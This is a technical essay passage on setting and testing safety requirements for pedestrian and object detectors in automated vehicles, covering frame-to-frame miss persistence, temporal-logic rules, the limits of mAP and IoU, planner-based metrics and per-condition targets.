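| Figure in the study | Stated origin | Can a reader reproduce it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.66 m | The safe area within the lane | No, the calculation is left for a later paper |
| No marking reported in at most 79.8% of frames | The limit of 94 frames in a row | Yes, if frames are independent |
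| Accuracy of at least 0.973 | Errors that become 5% more likely with each frame, over 143 frames | Only with probabilities above 1 |
| Accuracy of at least 0.889, the requirement chosen | A balance with other safeguards and test results | No, there is no calculation |
| Recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995 | A combination of the limits above | No, the limits give 0.88 and 0.87 |

Accuracy here means the share of frames in which the detector correctly reports either a marking or the absence of one. To get 0.973, the study starts with an unknown error rate in the first frame and multiplies it by 1.05 for each further frame, because an error makes another one more likely. The probability that all 143 frames are wrong, calculated as the product of these error rates, must stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. This does give a first-frame error rate of 0.027, and therefore an accuracy of 0.973. But the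 error rates exceed 1 after 75 frames and reach about 27 in the last frame, which is impossible for a probability. If they were capped at 1, the same calculation would allow a first-frame error rate of 24%.

The chosen accuracy of 0.889 allows about four times as many errors as 0.973. The study describes 0.889 as a practical lower bound that accounts for other safeguards, but it doesn't give the effect of any safeguard, so a reader cannot tell whether the figure is strict or lax. Substituting 0.889 into the study's probability formula gives a value of more than 10⁷⁸, although a probability cannot exceed 1.

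For recall and precision, the study combines two limits. Errors may occur in at most 2.7% of frames, and the detector must report a marking in at least 20.2%. Recall is lowest if all the errors are misses, at 0.202/0.229 = 0.88. Precision is lowest if they are all false alarms, at 0.175/0.202 = 0.87. The published requirements are stricter, with a recall of 0.910 and a precision of 0.995, but meeting them doesn't guarantee the limits they are supposed to come from. A detector with those values can still be wrong in 9.4% of frames. Its accuracy would always be at least 0.906, so the separate accuracy requirement of 0.889 is redundant.

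The units are also inconsistent. The study applies the limit of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to one stretch of 143 frames, but it starts from an hourly limit, and an hour contains about 2,500 separate stretches of that length. If each could fail with that probability, the total would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, some 300 times what the study allows for perception.

The study's template for writing such requirements is more useful. Each requirement must state the context, the measure, the limit, the number of frames over which it applies, the permitted probability of failure and the confidence in the result. For the crossing, such a requirement might read: "In daylight on urban roads, the detector shall return three correct boxes in a row for each pedestrian within 30 frames of the car's reaching 50 m, with a probability of failure of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter, at 95% confidence." The 30 frames are what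 remains of the 45 spare ones after allowing half a second for the planner and brakes, and the probability is the error budget of the invented driverless car. Unlike "1 in 5", this requirement leaves little room for different interpretations.

### When one miss leads to the next

The 79.8% limit on empty frames, the only limit in the table that can be reproduced, depends heavily on whether frames are independent. It is the 94th root of the permitted probability, since 0.798⁹⁴ is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. If frames were independent, the detector could return nothing in four frames out of five, because 94 empty frames in a row would still be unlikely enough to stay within the permitted probability. If instead one empty frame meant that all 94 were empty, the permitted share of empty frames would be 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, more than a billion times smaller.

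As in the example of the taxiing aircraft, a much stricter budget would barely change the limit for independent frames. If the budget of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ had to cover a whole hour, which contains about 3,800 separate stretches of 94 frames, the permitted share of empty frames would only fall from 80% to 73%.

Real detectors lie somewhere between the extremes. In a simple model, an empty frame is followed by another with a fixed probability *r*. The chance that 94 frames in a row are all empty is then the overall share of empty frames multiplied by *r*⁹³. To keep this at 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the detector has to meet these limits:

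| Chance that an empty frame follows another | Average length of a gap | Permitted share of empty frames |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 5 frames | 62% |
| 90% | 10 frames | 1 in 93,000 |
| 95% | 20 frames | 1 in 14 million |
| 99% | 100 frames | 1 in 650 million |
| 100% | unlimited | 1 in 1.7 billion |

If the average gap grows from 5 frames (0.05 seconds) to 10 (0.1 seconds), the permitted share falls by a factor of more than 50,000. A developer who has measured the detector's miss rate to three decimal places, but not how long its gaps last, therefore knows very little about whether the detector meets the budget.

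Even this model is too optimistic, because it assumes that every gap has the same chance of ending at each frame. Some gaps have a lasting cause, such as worn-off paint. At 112 km/h, a car travels 29 m in 94 frames, so any longer stretch of missing paint exceeds the allowance, however well the detector performs elsewhere. Shahbeigi and colleagues acknowledge that no probabilistic guarantee covers a failure that a particular input always triggers. Developers must find and remove such failures.

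Several recent papers describe misses that are strongly correlated between frames. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) says that detectors often miss objects in consecutive frames or suddenly lose confidence in them. *TRIM* (2026), which proposes a monitor for lidar detectors, says that failures often develop gradually as an object disappears behind another, a sensor degrades or the scene becomes more complex. A miss with one of these causes is likely to continue until the cause is gone.

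Other misses are brief. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video on small computers, is designed to handle "detector flicker", in which the score of a visible object falls below the threshold for a moment because of blur or a change of light. If an object recently had a high score, the software keeps it for up to two missed frames in a row, then removes it as usual. This would be enough for a detector that met the strict reading of "1 in 5". It would not help if the detector missed a pedestrian for a whole second, and a longer allowance would make the car react for longer to objects that are no longer there.

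Testers can measure the difference directly. *Following the Flow* (2026) records the longest run of misses for each object and divides it by the time the object was present. The comparison detectors tended to find objects in short bursts with frequent gaps. Those were small objects seen by event cameras, which register changes in brightness instead of whole images, so the result may not carry over to pedestrians in front of a car. The measure would carry over if it used the length of the gap in seconds, which matters more for braking than the gap's share of the time the object was present. A one-second gap is 10% of a ten-second encounter, but it uses up two thirds of the reserve in front of the British crossing.

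### Persistence rules in temporal logic

Ordinary sentences are too imprecise for rules about successive frames, as "1 in 5" shows. Temporal logics for perception let engineers write these rules in a form that a program can check against a recording. Engineers have long used Signal Temporal Logic for quantities like speed, but it is poorly suited to camera data because the number of objects changes from frame to frame. Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), by Hekmatnejad and colleagues, adds ways to refer to each object in a frame, record when it was there, and compare its bounding box with others at different times.

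The strict reading of "1 in 5" means that after each miss, the next four frames have to be free of misses. In the style of STPL, this is

□ ∀*p*@*x* ( missed(*p*) → □ ( 1 ≤ *F* − *x* ≤ 4 → ¬missed(*p*) ) )

The square means "always", the arrow means "if, then", and ¬ means "not". The quantifier ∀*p*@*x* goes through every annotated pedestrian *p* in a frame and stores that frame's number as *x*. *F* is the number of the frame being examined, so *F* − *x* counts the frames since the miss. "Missed" is shorthand for a longer expression that compares the annotated box with the detected ones. The lenient reading is harder to write because STPL has no operator that counts misses over a whole recording.

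Many of Hekmatnejad and colleagues' example rules need no ground truth. One requires every new object to appear in the next two frames, provided these come within a second. Another requires a pedestrian detected with a score above 0.8 to keep a score above 0.7, and a box that overlaps no other, for the next second. A third forbids an object's score from dropping by more than 10% within two seconds, unless the frame rate falls below 10 frames per second during the first second. They tested these rules on the output of SqueezeDet, an image detector, for six frames of KITTI street scenes. The output violated the first and third rules and satisfied the second.

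It passed only because the rule applies to pedestrians who score above 0.8, and the highest score was exactly 0.80. A detector with low scores would satisfy the rule however erratic its output was. A more serious gap is that a pedestrian whom the detector never finds cannot violate any rule that begins with a detection. Such rules can reveal inconsistent detection, but a developer who wants to limit sustained misses still needs annotated recordings or a second sensor.

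The rules also depend on the tracker, because "the same pedestrian" means an object with the same identification number. If the tracker swaps two people's numbers, a rule may report a disappearance that never happened. Hekmatnejad and colleagues offer the alternative of checking for an overlapping box of the same class. This makes the formulas longer and works only if the frame rate is high enough for an object's boxes to overlap in consecutive frames.

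Consistency rules can also find mistakes in the ground truth. One rule is that if a confidently detected object disappears while it is well away from the edge of the image, another object must be hiding it. Hekmatnejad and colleagues applied this rule to the human-made labels of 21 KITTI recordings and found inconsistent labels for hidden objects in 17 of them. In one recording, a car was marked "largely occluded" in three frames where this did not fit the other labels. Such errors matter for persistence targets because a wrong label in a single frame can create or conceal a gap in a pedestrian's record.

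A car can check some of these rules while it drives. Balakrishnan and colleagues built a monitor for a closely related logic and connected it to a driving simulator, in which a cyclist crosses a badly lit road and a half-hidden pedestrian steps out. One rule requires that any object away from the edges of the image with a score above 0.8 also appeared in the previous frame with a score above 0.7. The check took 7 microseconds with two objects in view and about half a millisecond with ten, far less than the 33 milliseconds between frames at 30 frames per second. But the time grew almost fortyfold between five objects and ten, and a busy crossing can have many more than ten.

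Researchers are still extending what such languages can express. *Spatio-Temporal Grounding of Large Language Models from Perception Streams* (2026) extends a search tool for driving recordings with queries it could not previously handle, such as finding all frames in which the same pedestrian is present for five frames. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) does not use boxes. Its monitor converts each camera image into a list of numbers, measures how close this is to the numbers for a set of example images, and applies temporal rules to the result. Such a monitor might catch a pedestrian for whom the detector returned no box, but engineers would have to choose and justify another threshold, for how close the numbers must be.

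Carmakers may find such targets most useful in contracts. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest formal rules as a common language between carmakers and suppliers, and ask whether a supplier's detector should correctly classify every object within the lidar's range or every object above a certain size in pixels. For a 1.7 m adult and the 50° lens, a minimum of 50 pixels corresponds to about 47 m, so a detector could meet the pixel requirement perfectly and still miss every adult of that height at 50 m.

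## Turning component targets into test measures for a model

A detector may be required to find pedestrians before the car is within 50 m of them, but the team that trains it works with labelled images and needs a measure it can recalculate after every training run. The usual choice is mean average precision (mAP), which leaves out much of what the requirement specifies, including the distance, the confidence threshold and the order of the frames.

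### Accuracy without true negatives

If a model classifies whole images by whether they contain a pedestrian, its accuracy is the share of images it classifies correctly. Its false positive rate is the share of pedestrian-free images in which it reports a pedestrian. Both figures require a count of true negatives, the cases where the model correctly reports nothing. An object detector's boxes don't provide that count. Hoss and colleagues define hits, misses and false alarms for objects but not true negatives, even though the draft of UL 4600 they examined calls for a false positive rate.

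If a tester creates true negatives by dividing each image into cells and counting the empty ones, the measured accuracy depends mostly on the number of cells. Suppose five images contain ten pedestrians, each in a separate cell, and the detector misses three of them and raises two false alarms. Its accuracy is 99% with 100 cells per image and 99.99% with 10,000. A detector that never returns a box would score 98% and 99.98%.

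A false positive rate makes sense for a yes-or-no question about a whole frame, such as whether there is a stop sign ahead. The tester can count the frames without a sign and report the share in which the detector wrongly found one.

### Stop signs within 80 m

Hawkins follows a requirement from the road to the training score in a worked example for ISO/PAS 8800, which the British standards body BSI published in January 2025. The vehicle's safety analysis sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Engineers combine this with the number of signs the car will meet, the frame rate, the number of detections the decision software needs and the braking distance. They arrive at three requirements:

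- The detector finds stop signs on the car's path in 95% of frames in which one is within 80 m.
- Where there is no stop sign, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- The reported position is within 1.2 m of the true one.

Hawkins doesn't give the permissible number of misses or the calculation, so nobody can check whether 95% is enough. The limit on false detections could mean that the detector must correctly report nothing in more than 99% of the frames without a sign, or that it may report a sign that isn't there with a probability of up to 99%. Paterson and colleagues limit false detections to less than 1% of frames in their version of the example, so the first meaning is surely the intended one. Even then, with a camera running at 30 frames a second, the detector could report a false sign about every three seconds before any tracking.

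Hawkins then replaces all three requirements with a single requirement that the model's mAP in detecting a stop sign be at least 0.90. The example gives neither an IoU limit nor a confidence threshold. Hawkins says the team must justify why 0.90 satisfies the three original requirements, but a small example shows that a model can reach 0.90 without satisfying them.

Suppose the team tests a detector on 100 frames with one stop sign each, all within 80 m, and 100 frames without a sign. The detector returns 80 correct boxes with scores above 0.6. It also returns four false alarms, in four different empty frames, with scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and another 16 correct boxes with scores between 0.2 and 0.4. It never finds the remaining four signs. Its average precision is 0.95, comfortably above the limit, but the car has to use one threshold:

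| Confidence threshold | Signs found (at least 95% required) | Empty frames with a false sign (less than 1% allowed) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 80% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 4% |

No threshold meets both requirements. At a threshold of 0.6, the car never receives the 16 correct boxes with lower scores, but those boxes still raise the average precision. An even simpler detector, which finds 90 of the 100 signs and raises no false alarms, has an average precision of exactly 0.90 but can't find 95% of the signs at any threshold.

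The score also depends on the mix of test images. If the team used 10,000 empty frames instead of 100 and the detector still raised a false alarm in 4% of them, its average precision would fall from 0.95 to 0.83. It would then fail the mAP requirement, although its error rates per frame had not changed. Averaging over classes can hide even a very poor result for one class. The data in Hawkins's example originally had 43 classes of sign. If a team averaged over all of them and 42 had an average precision of 0.92, the mAP would reach 0.90 even if stop signs had an average precision of 0.06.

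The position requirement is the hardest to convert, because IoU compares areas in the image and the limit is in metres. For safety, the team has to show that every box that passes the IoU limit puts the sign within 1.2 m of its true position. Hawkins suggests showing the converse, that any box that fails the IoU limit also violates the distance limit, but that would prove only that the IoU limit is no stricter than necessary. A single camera is unlikely to meet the safety requirement. Through a 50° lens with an image 1,280 pixels wide, a sign 75 cm across is about 13 pixels wide at 80 m. If the car judged distance by the sign's size, a box one pixel too small in both width and height would put the sign almost 7 m too far away, but its IoU would still be 0.85.

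The team could instead test the three requirements directly. It would set the threshold the car will use, select the frames with a sign within 80 m, and count a detection as correct if the estimated position is within 1.2 m of the true one. It would separately report the share of frames without a sign in which the model detects one. These tests need data with measured distances, which cost more than boxes drawn on images. mAP is still useful for comparing models before the team chooses a threshold.

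### What the overlap of two boxes leaves out

Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector returns a box of 80 by 125 pixels that encloses it completely. The IoU is 4,000/10,000, or 0.4. With the common minimum of 0.5, this counts as a miss and a false alarm, although a car would be right to brake for the box. Now suppose the pedestrian is in mid-stride, with a true box 60 pixels wide and 100 high. The predicted box covers its full height but only 42 pixels of its width, cutting off the leading leg. The IoU is 0.7, so the detection counts as correct. If the pedestrian is 1.7 m tall, the planner treats about 30 cm of the person, on the side they are moving towards, as free space.

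*Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) proposes two conditions to replace overlap. Seen from the car, the predicted box must cover the whole object, and it must not be farther away than the object. Coverage is measured by intersection over ground truth (IoGT), which divides the shared area by the area of the true box alone. In the examples above, the oversized box gets an IoGT of 1 and the one that leaves out the leg gets 0.7. The distance score is the true distance divided by the predicted one, capped at 1. For a truck 20 m away, a predicted distance of 22 m scores 0.91 and one of 18 m scores 1.

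Liao and colleagues keep an accuracy measure alongside the safety measure because a detector could get a perfect safety score by putting every box directly in front of the car. They also point out that surveys have found more than ten ways of calculating mAP, so a developer can choose the one that gives its detector the highest score.

The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which comes with a widely used set of street scenes, avoids IoU by matching boxes according to the distance between their centres. Half of it is mAP, and the other half measures errors in the position, size, orientation, speed and attributes of the matched boxes:

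NDS = ½ [ mAP + average of (1 − min(1, error)) ]

Matching by centre distance has a similar problem at the distance limit. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) notes that with a 2 m limit, an object detected 2.1 m from its true position counts as a miss, even if a real planner could cope with the error.

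### Weighting errors by distance and braking

The simplest way to make a measure reflect danger is to weight each object by the inverse of its distance, so that missing a pedestrian 10 m away counts five times as much as missing one 50 m away. This weighting ignores motion, even though a car 10 m ahead that is pulling away is less urgent than a stopped car 50 m ahead. Other measures use the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed.

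Kaul and colleagues go a step further and calculate how hard the car would have to brake. For an object moving at constant speed, the required deceleration is

*a* = Δ*v*² / ( 2 (*R* − Δ*v* × *t*) )

where Δ*v* is the closing speed, *R* the distance and *t* the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. If a car at 50 km/h misses a stationary object, it needs 1.7 m/s² when the object is 60 m away, 4.6 m/s² at 25 m and 8.9 m/s² at 15 m. They treat anything up to 2 m/s² as comfortable and anything from 4 m/s² as critical, and score each missed object by the highest deceleration required while the detector was missing it. For objects that speed up or slow down, they add the object's acceleration to the calculation.

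False alarms have a separate score, which is the average deceleration a ghost object would require multiplied by how long the ghost persists. This can reverse a ranking based on counts. On nuScenes, the system CenterPoint produced more ghost cars than AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239) but caused a third less false braking in total, because its ghosts required less braking on average. The score is in metres per second, but it isn't a real loss of speed. The worst ghost scored 200 m/s (720 km/h) because the formula keeps adding up braking after the car would have stopped.

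Depending on the detector and dataset, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds for a critical error. Many of the rest were probably harmless too, because the filter for possible collisions ignores lanes. On nuScenes, about 90% of the missed cars rated critical were outside the ego vehicle's path, typically more than 20 m to the side. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find errors worth investigating, not to certify safety.

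Some researchers combine such weights into a single safety score. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) penalises missed objects that the car could hit and accounts for when objects are detected. *EPSM* scores lane detection as well as object detection and gives more weight to the worse result. Both papers acknowledge that a good score doesn't guarantee a safe vehicle. A limit on a combined score would be as hard to link to what happens on the road as Hawkins's mAP of 0.90.

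A measure in metres is easier to compare with a requirement. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) defines one as the greatest range at which a detector's results are consistently above a chosen threshold. It multiplies each detection's IoU by its confidence score and estimates how the mean and spread of the product change with distance. A team could compare this range with a target of 50 m or 80 m, but would still have to justify the threshold.

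### Testing only objects that may require a reaction

*Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (Mori, Storms and Peters, 2023) selects which objects a motorway test has to include, rather than weighting every object. An object is relevant if it could restrict the car's safe actions, assuming the worst about everything unknown. This selection can greatly change the result. If a detector misses 30 of 1,000 vehicles, its recall is 97%, but if only 50 of those vehicles were relevant and it missed 20 of them, its recall on relevant vehicles is 60%.

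For a vehicle ahead that is moving in the same direction, the worst case is that it brakes as hard as physically possible while the car behind is still accelerating. The vehicle is relevant if the gap is smaller than

*v*₁*t* + ½*a*ₘ*t*² + (*v*₁ + *a*ₘ*t*)² / (2*b*) − *v*₂² / (2*a*ₘ)

where *v*₁ is the speed of the car behind, *v*₂ that of the vehicle ahead, *t* the reaction time (1.5 seconds), *a*ₘ the greatest possible acceleration or braking (10 m/s²) and *b* the braking the car can rely on (7 m/s²). For a car driving at 130 km/h behind one at 100 km/h, the limit is 213 m.

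About half of this distance comes from the formula's assumption that the car accelerates at 10 m/s² throughout the reaction time, which would take it from 130 to 184 km/h in 1.5 seconds. If the car kept its speed, the limit would be 109 m. Mori and colleagues exaggerate on purpose, because wrongly excluding an object would hide a dangerous miss, while including a harmless one only makes the test stricter.

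Mori and colleagues found relevant vehicles up to about 250 m ahead in recordings of German motorways, and up to 400 m away in other situations, such as merging. The true limits may be higher, because the recorded stretches were only about 420 m long. Many benchmarks exclude objects beyond a fixed distance or below a certain size in the image, so a detector could do well on them without being tested on the distant vehicles that matter at motorway speed. The method specifies which objects the detector must find, but not how often or how precisely it must find them, and Mori and colleagues know of no established way to validate the selection.

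### Comparing plans instead of boxes

Another approach is to run a planner twice, once with the annotated objects and once with the detected ones, and compare the results. If a miss doesn't change the plan, it costs nothing. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network on recorded driving to predict where a car will be over the next four seconds. For each moment it gives every position *x* a probability, *p*(*x*) with the annotated objects and *q*(*x*) with the detected ones. Their measure, PKL, adds up the difference over all these moments:

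PKL = Σ *p*(*x*) ln( *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*) )

Suppose there are only two possible positions, one for braking and one for driving on. With a pedestrian ahead, the planner gives braking a probability of 90%. If the detector misses the pedestrian and that probability falls to 10%, the PKL is 1.76. If the detector misses a parked car and the probability of driving on changes from 90% to 88%, the PKL is 0.002, close to the 0 that perfect detection gives.

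Philion and colleagues showed people scenes in which PKL and standard measures differed on which detections were worse, and people agreed with PKL 79% of the time. PKL also rose when they removed closer or faster cars, while NDS hardly changed. But agreement with human judgement is not evidence of fewer crashes, and PKL measures how much the plan changes rather than how dangerous the change is. In the two-position example, braking for an object that isn't there would get the same PKL, 1.76, as failing to brake for a pedestrian.

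The result also depends on the planner. The top guess of the planner that Philion and colleagues used put the car in the correct 30 cm square only 19% of the time. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021) argues that a planner trained on perfect boxes may not react like one that engineers have tuned to a real detector. It proposes measuring the error, in metres, in the distance from the car to the object's near side. This needs no planner, so it is more practical for a supplier who doesn't know which planner the carmaker will use.

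### Whether better scores mean better driving

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested how well detection scores predict driving. They put 16 lidar detectors one after another into the same simulated car, with the same tracker and planner, and had each drive 36 city routes. Testing one detector this way took three days, whereas calculating its scores took four minutes. The driving score in the table combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations, and the displacement measures compare plans made with true and detected objects:

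| Measure | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision (IoU 0.7) | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average displacement of the plan | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Final displacement of the plan | 0.703 | 0.653 |

Ordinary scores did better than their critics might expect, and the planner-centred measures tested, which did not include PKL, did worse. Weighting average precision by inverse distance raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score. The differences between measures are uncertain. With 16 detectors, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.85 runs from about 0.62 to 0.95. The detectors were also only eight designs, each tested after 36 and after 72 hours of training, so they varied less than 16 separate designs would.

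In a later simulation study, *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a score they had designed, which combines NDS with the coverage and distance conditions. Its correlation with the collision rate was 0.925, against 0.806 for NDS and 0.699 for mAP. They also trained a complete driving model to give more weight to the parts of an object nearest the car. The share of its planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, but its NDS also fell, from 52.4% to 51.5%, so a team that selected models by NDS would have rejected the safer one.

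Research on planners gives another reason to be cautious about displacement. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* found no significant correlation (−0.36) between a planner's distance from the path a human drove and its driving score in a simulator. For eight planners, a score based on briefly simulating the planned path had a rank correlation of 0.90 with driving performance.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) and *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) both compare planners, not detectors. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar found an even weaker link between scores on recorded data and simulated driving than earlier studies had.

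A correlation across detectors is also weak evidence about individual situations. In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Pham Cong and Luong (2026) ran the same detector at low and high image resolution and compared the resulting driving decisions frame by frame. Across tests, the higher resolution made the decision worse in 34% to 62% of the frames where it made a difference. In one set of braking tests, 76% of the frames with worse decisions had a new false alarm that the controller reacted to, while 62% of the frames with better decisions had a newly detected object that mattered. Requiring detections to persist for three frames changed the share of worse decisions by at most 6.8 percentage points.

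On average, higher resolution removed about half of the braking error on KITTI, but 1.1% on all 850 nuScenes scenes, with a 95% interval from −18% to +17%. These figures are for single decisions, and later frames can correct a bad one. Pham Cong and Luong also let a simulated car drive on for eight seconds. The outcome changed in 70 cases and agreed with the single-frame result in 57% of them, which they could not distinguish from chance.

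Liao and colleagues estimate that adding roadside sensors, which raises a safety-weighted mAP by 7.5 points, would cut collisions at an intersection from 5.48 to 2.67 a year. They calculate the reduction by multiplying the 7.5 points by an assumed correlation of 0.8 and by the ratio of two standard deviations, √5.48 for collisions and 5 points for the score. But √5.48 is how much the yearly count varies by chance, and the formula requires how much collision rates vary between detectors. With collisions counted per decade, the same method would predict a reduction of 0.9 a year instead of 2.8. They acknowledge that the estimate rests on strong assumptions, but a result that depends on the length of the counting period can't justify any particular limit on a detection score.

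## Setting targets for each condition and group of road users

A detector can have a high average recall and still miss many people at night. Suppose it finds 99% of pedestrians by day and 80% at night, and 95% of the car's encounters with pedestrians happen by day. Its average recall is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 80%, or about 98%, so it meets a target of 98%. But the 5% of encounters that happen at night account for 51% of all misses. If retraining raised recall to 99.9% by day and lowered it to 65% at night, the average would rise slightly, to 98.2%.

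The average also depends on the test data. If half of the test images showed night scenes, the original detector would score 89.5% and fail.

To avoid both problems, a developer can divide the test data into slices, or subsets that share a property such as distance, weather or the age of the pedestrians, and set a target for each. Czarnecki and Salay recommend that a perception specification state the detection range and permitted uncertainty for each scenario, and that it cover lighting, occlusion, clothing and the density of pedestrians. Feifel (2025), in *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, argues that detecting a pedestrian crossing directly in front of the car requires higher accuracy than detecting someone on a distant bench. But four kinds of weather, three levels of light, four distances and two age groups already make 96 combinations,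 so the developer has to choose the ones that matter.

### The same target, a weighted target or no driving at night

The simplest option is to set the same target for every condition and group. For the detector in the example, a 98% target would mean cutting the night-time miss rate from 20% to 2%. Every pedestrian then gets the same protection, and the developer doesn't have to predict how often the car will drive in the dark. The risk is that the developer sets the common target low enough for the detector to meet in the worst condition, which makes it far too lenient for daytime.

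A developer can instead weight each condition by exposure and severity, as when calculating a vehicle's total risk. If a miss at night were twice as likely to kill, nights would account for 68% of the deaths in the example, so improving detection at night would be the obvious priority.

Weighting can also produce very unequal limits. Suppose 5% of encounters happen at night, and the developer allows misses in 1% of all encounters, divided equally between day and night. The detector may then miss about 0.5% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night. The total is the same as with a uniform limit of 1%, but a pedestrian at night is 19 times as likely to be missed in each encounter as one by day. A rare condition gets a lenient limit because it is rare, so a developer who uses weights should also cap the miss rate in any single condition.

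The last option is to exclude the condition from the ODD. Without night driving, the example car would have 5% fewer encounters and 51% fewer misses. Exclusion makes the car less useful, and it works only if the car can recognise the limits of its ODD, including when dusk or a snow shower arrives mid-trip. It also works only for conditions that a car can avoid, so a developer can exclude night or snow from a city taxi's ODD but not the presence of children.

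### Losses in bad weather and darkness

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, measured how much detectors lose in conditions missing from their training data. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, an American collection of driving scenes, and tested them on ACDC, a collection of street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. These are the results for YOLO11m, the most accurate of the five in clear weather:

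| | Clear day | Fog | Snow | Rain | Night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People in the test images | 4,242 | 238 | 778 | 1,826 | 829 |
| Recall for people | 55% | 45% | 47% | 42% | 36% |
| Average precision for people | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| mAP (cars, buses, trucks, people) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

A target for pedestrians has to use results for pedestrians, because a few vehicles can account for most of a change in mAP. In fog, mAP rose slightly although average precision for people fell by a tenth. The rise came mainly from buses, of which the fog images contained only 23. At night, nearly three quarters of the fall in mAP came from 57 buses and 22 trucks. *Beyond Boundaries* (2025) notes that ACDC's validation images for night contain no buses.

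The clear-weather figures come from a different dataset, so different streets and cameras may explain some of the difference. The detectors were also trained without any data from bad weather or darkness, unlike a detector that a carmaker would sell for those conditions. The figures are a warning about untested conditions, but they don't show how well a production detector works at night.

Mahin and colleagues also rank detectors by the share of clear-weather mAP they keep in the other conditions. Faster R-CNN, an older design, came first with 80%, ahead of YOLO11m with 75%. But YOLO11m had the higher average mAP in those conditions, 0.51 against 0.45. Faster R-CNN kept a larger share only because its clear-weather mAP was lower, at 0.56, so a target that limits the relative loss would favour the less accurate detector.

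Vision-language models, general-purpose AI models that process images and text, may cope better with degraded scenes. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection*, Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared ten of them with two specialised detectors, YOLOv5 and the newer RT-DETRv4, on 1,126 difficult traffic images. Google's Gemini 3 had the highest overall recall and the highest mAP at an IoU limit of 0.5, without training on these images.

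It did so using rulers that the researchers drew along the top and left edges of each image so that the models could read off coordinates. Without the rulers, Gemini 3's mAP fell from 0.695 to 0.525, and RT-DETRv4 was better on every measure. The vision-language models were also too slow for real-time driving, and Zhou and colleagues suggest using them as a second check on a faster detector.

Their results also show that artificially degraded images are a poor substitute for naturally degraded ones. Gemini 3 had the highest mAP at the 0.5 limit on images with natural rain, snow or glare, but YOLOv5 had the highest on images that the dataset's creators had degraded by hand.

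### Human sight as a yardstick

None of these measurements determines how good a detector should be in fog or frost. One possible target is to recognise whatever a person would. Detectors don't always do this. When Feifel added a little noise (scattered black and white dots) to a street scene, a state-of-the-art detector no longer found the pedestrian right in front of the car.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, turned this idea into requirements that a program can check. They showed photographs to about 2,000 people online, some intact and some degraded in one of eight ways, such as frost, blur or low contrast. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise, and the participant chose between "car" and "not car". Each kind of degradation had 1,000 pairs of original and degraded images. Five people judged each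 image, and nobody saw two versions of the same one.

The step from these answers to a requirement works like this:

1. A formula rates the visible change in each degraded image from 0 (invisible, or an improvement) to 1. It subtracts a standard estimate of the remaining visual information from 1.
2. The researchers sort the images by this rating and find the point at which people's accuracy drops significantly. For frost, it is 0.84.
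3. The requirement is that a model's accuracy on images with frost up to 0.84 be at least as high as on the originals.

A second requirement is consistency. People began to change their answers at a frost rating of 0.91, so up to that rating a model's answers must change no more often than they do for barely altered images. Developers can check this on unlabelled recordings because the check needs no ground truth.

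None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements at 95% confidence, though several came close on consistency. On images with frost, the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used network, fell from 99.57% to 99.07%, which more than doubled the number of errors.

A carmaker could not adopt these limits directly, because they apply to one task and one set of images. For frost, the limit was 0.84 on that set but 0.61 on a second set with much lower resolution. The experiment also tested whether models could classify an image, which is easier than locating a pedestrian in a street scene. The carmaker would have to repeat the experiment with pedestrians, using images from its own camera.

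The accuracy requirement also has two gaps. First, it compares a model's accuracy on degraded images only with the same model's accuracy on the originals. In one of the paper's illustrations, a model passes even though it is correct on only a third of the images in each set. The developer therefore needs a separate target for clear images. Second, the requirement averages over all strengths of frost up to the limit, so good results in light frost can hide failures in heavy frost.

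A more basic objection is that people and models fail on different images. A model may make an error because of a texture that nobody would notice, and it may recognise an object that people cannot make out. Even a model that is as accurate as people on average could miss pedestrians whom any driver would have seen.

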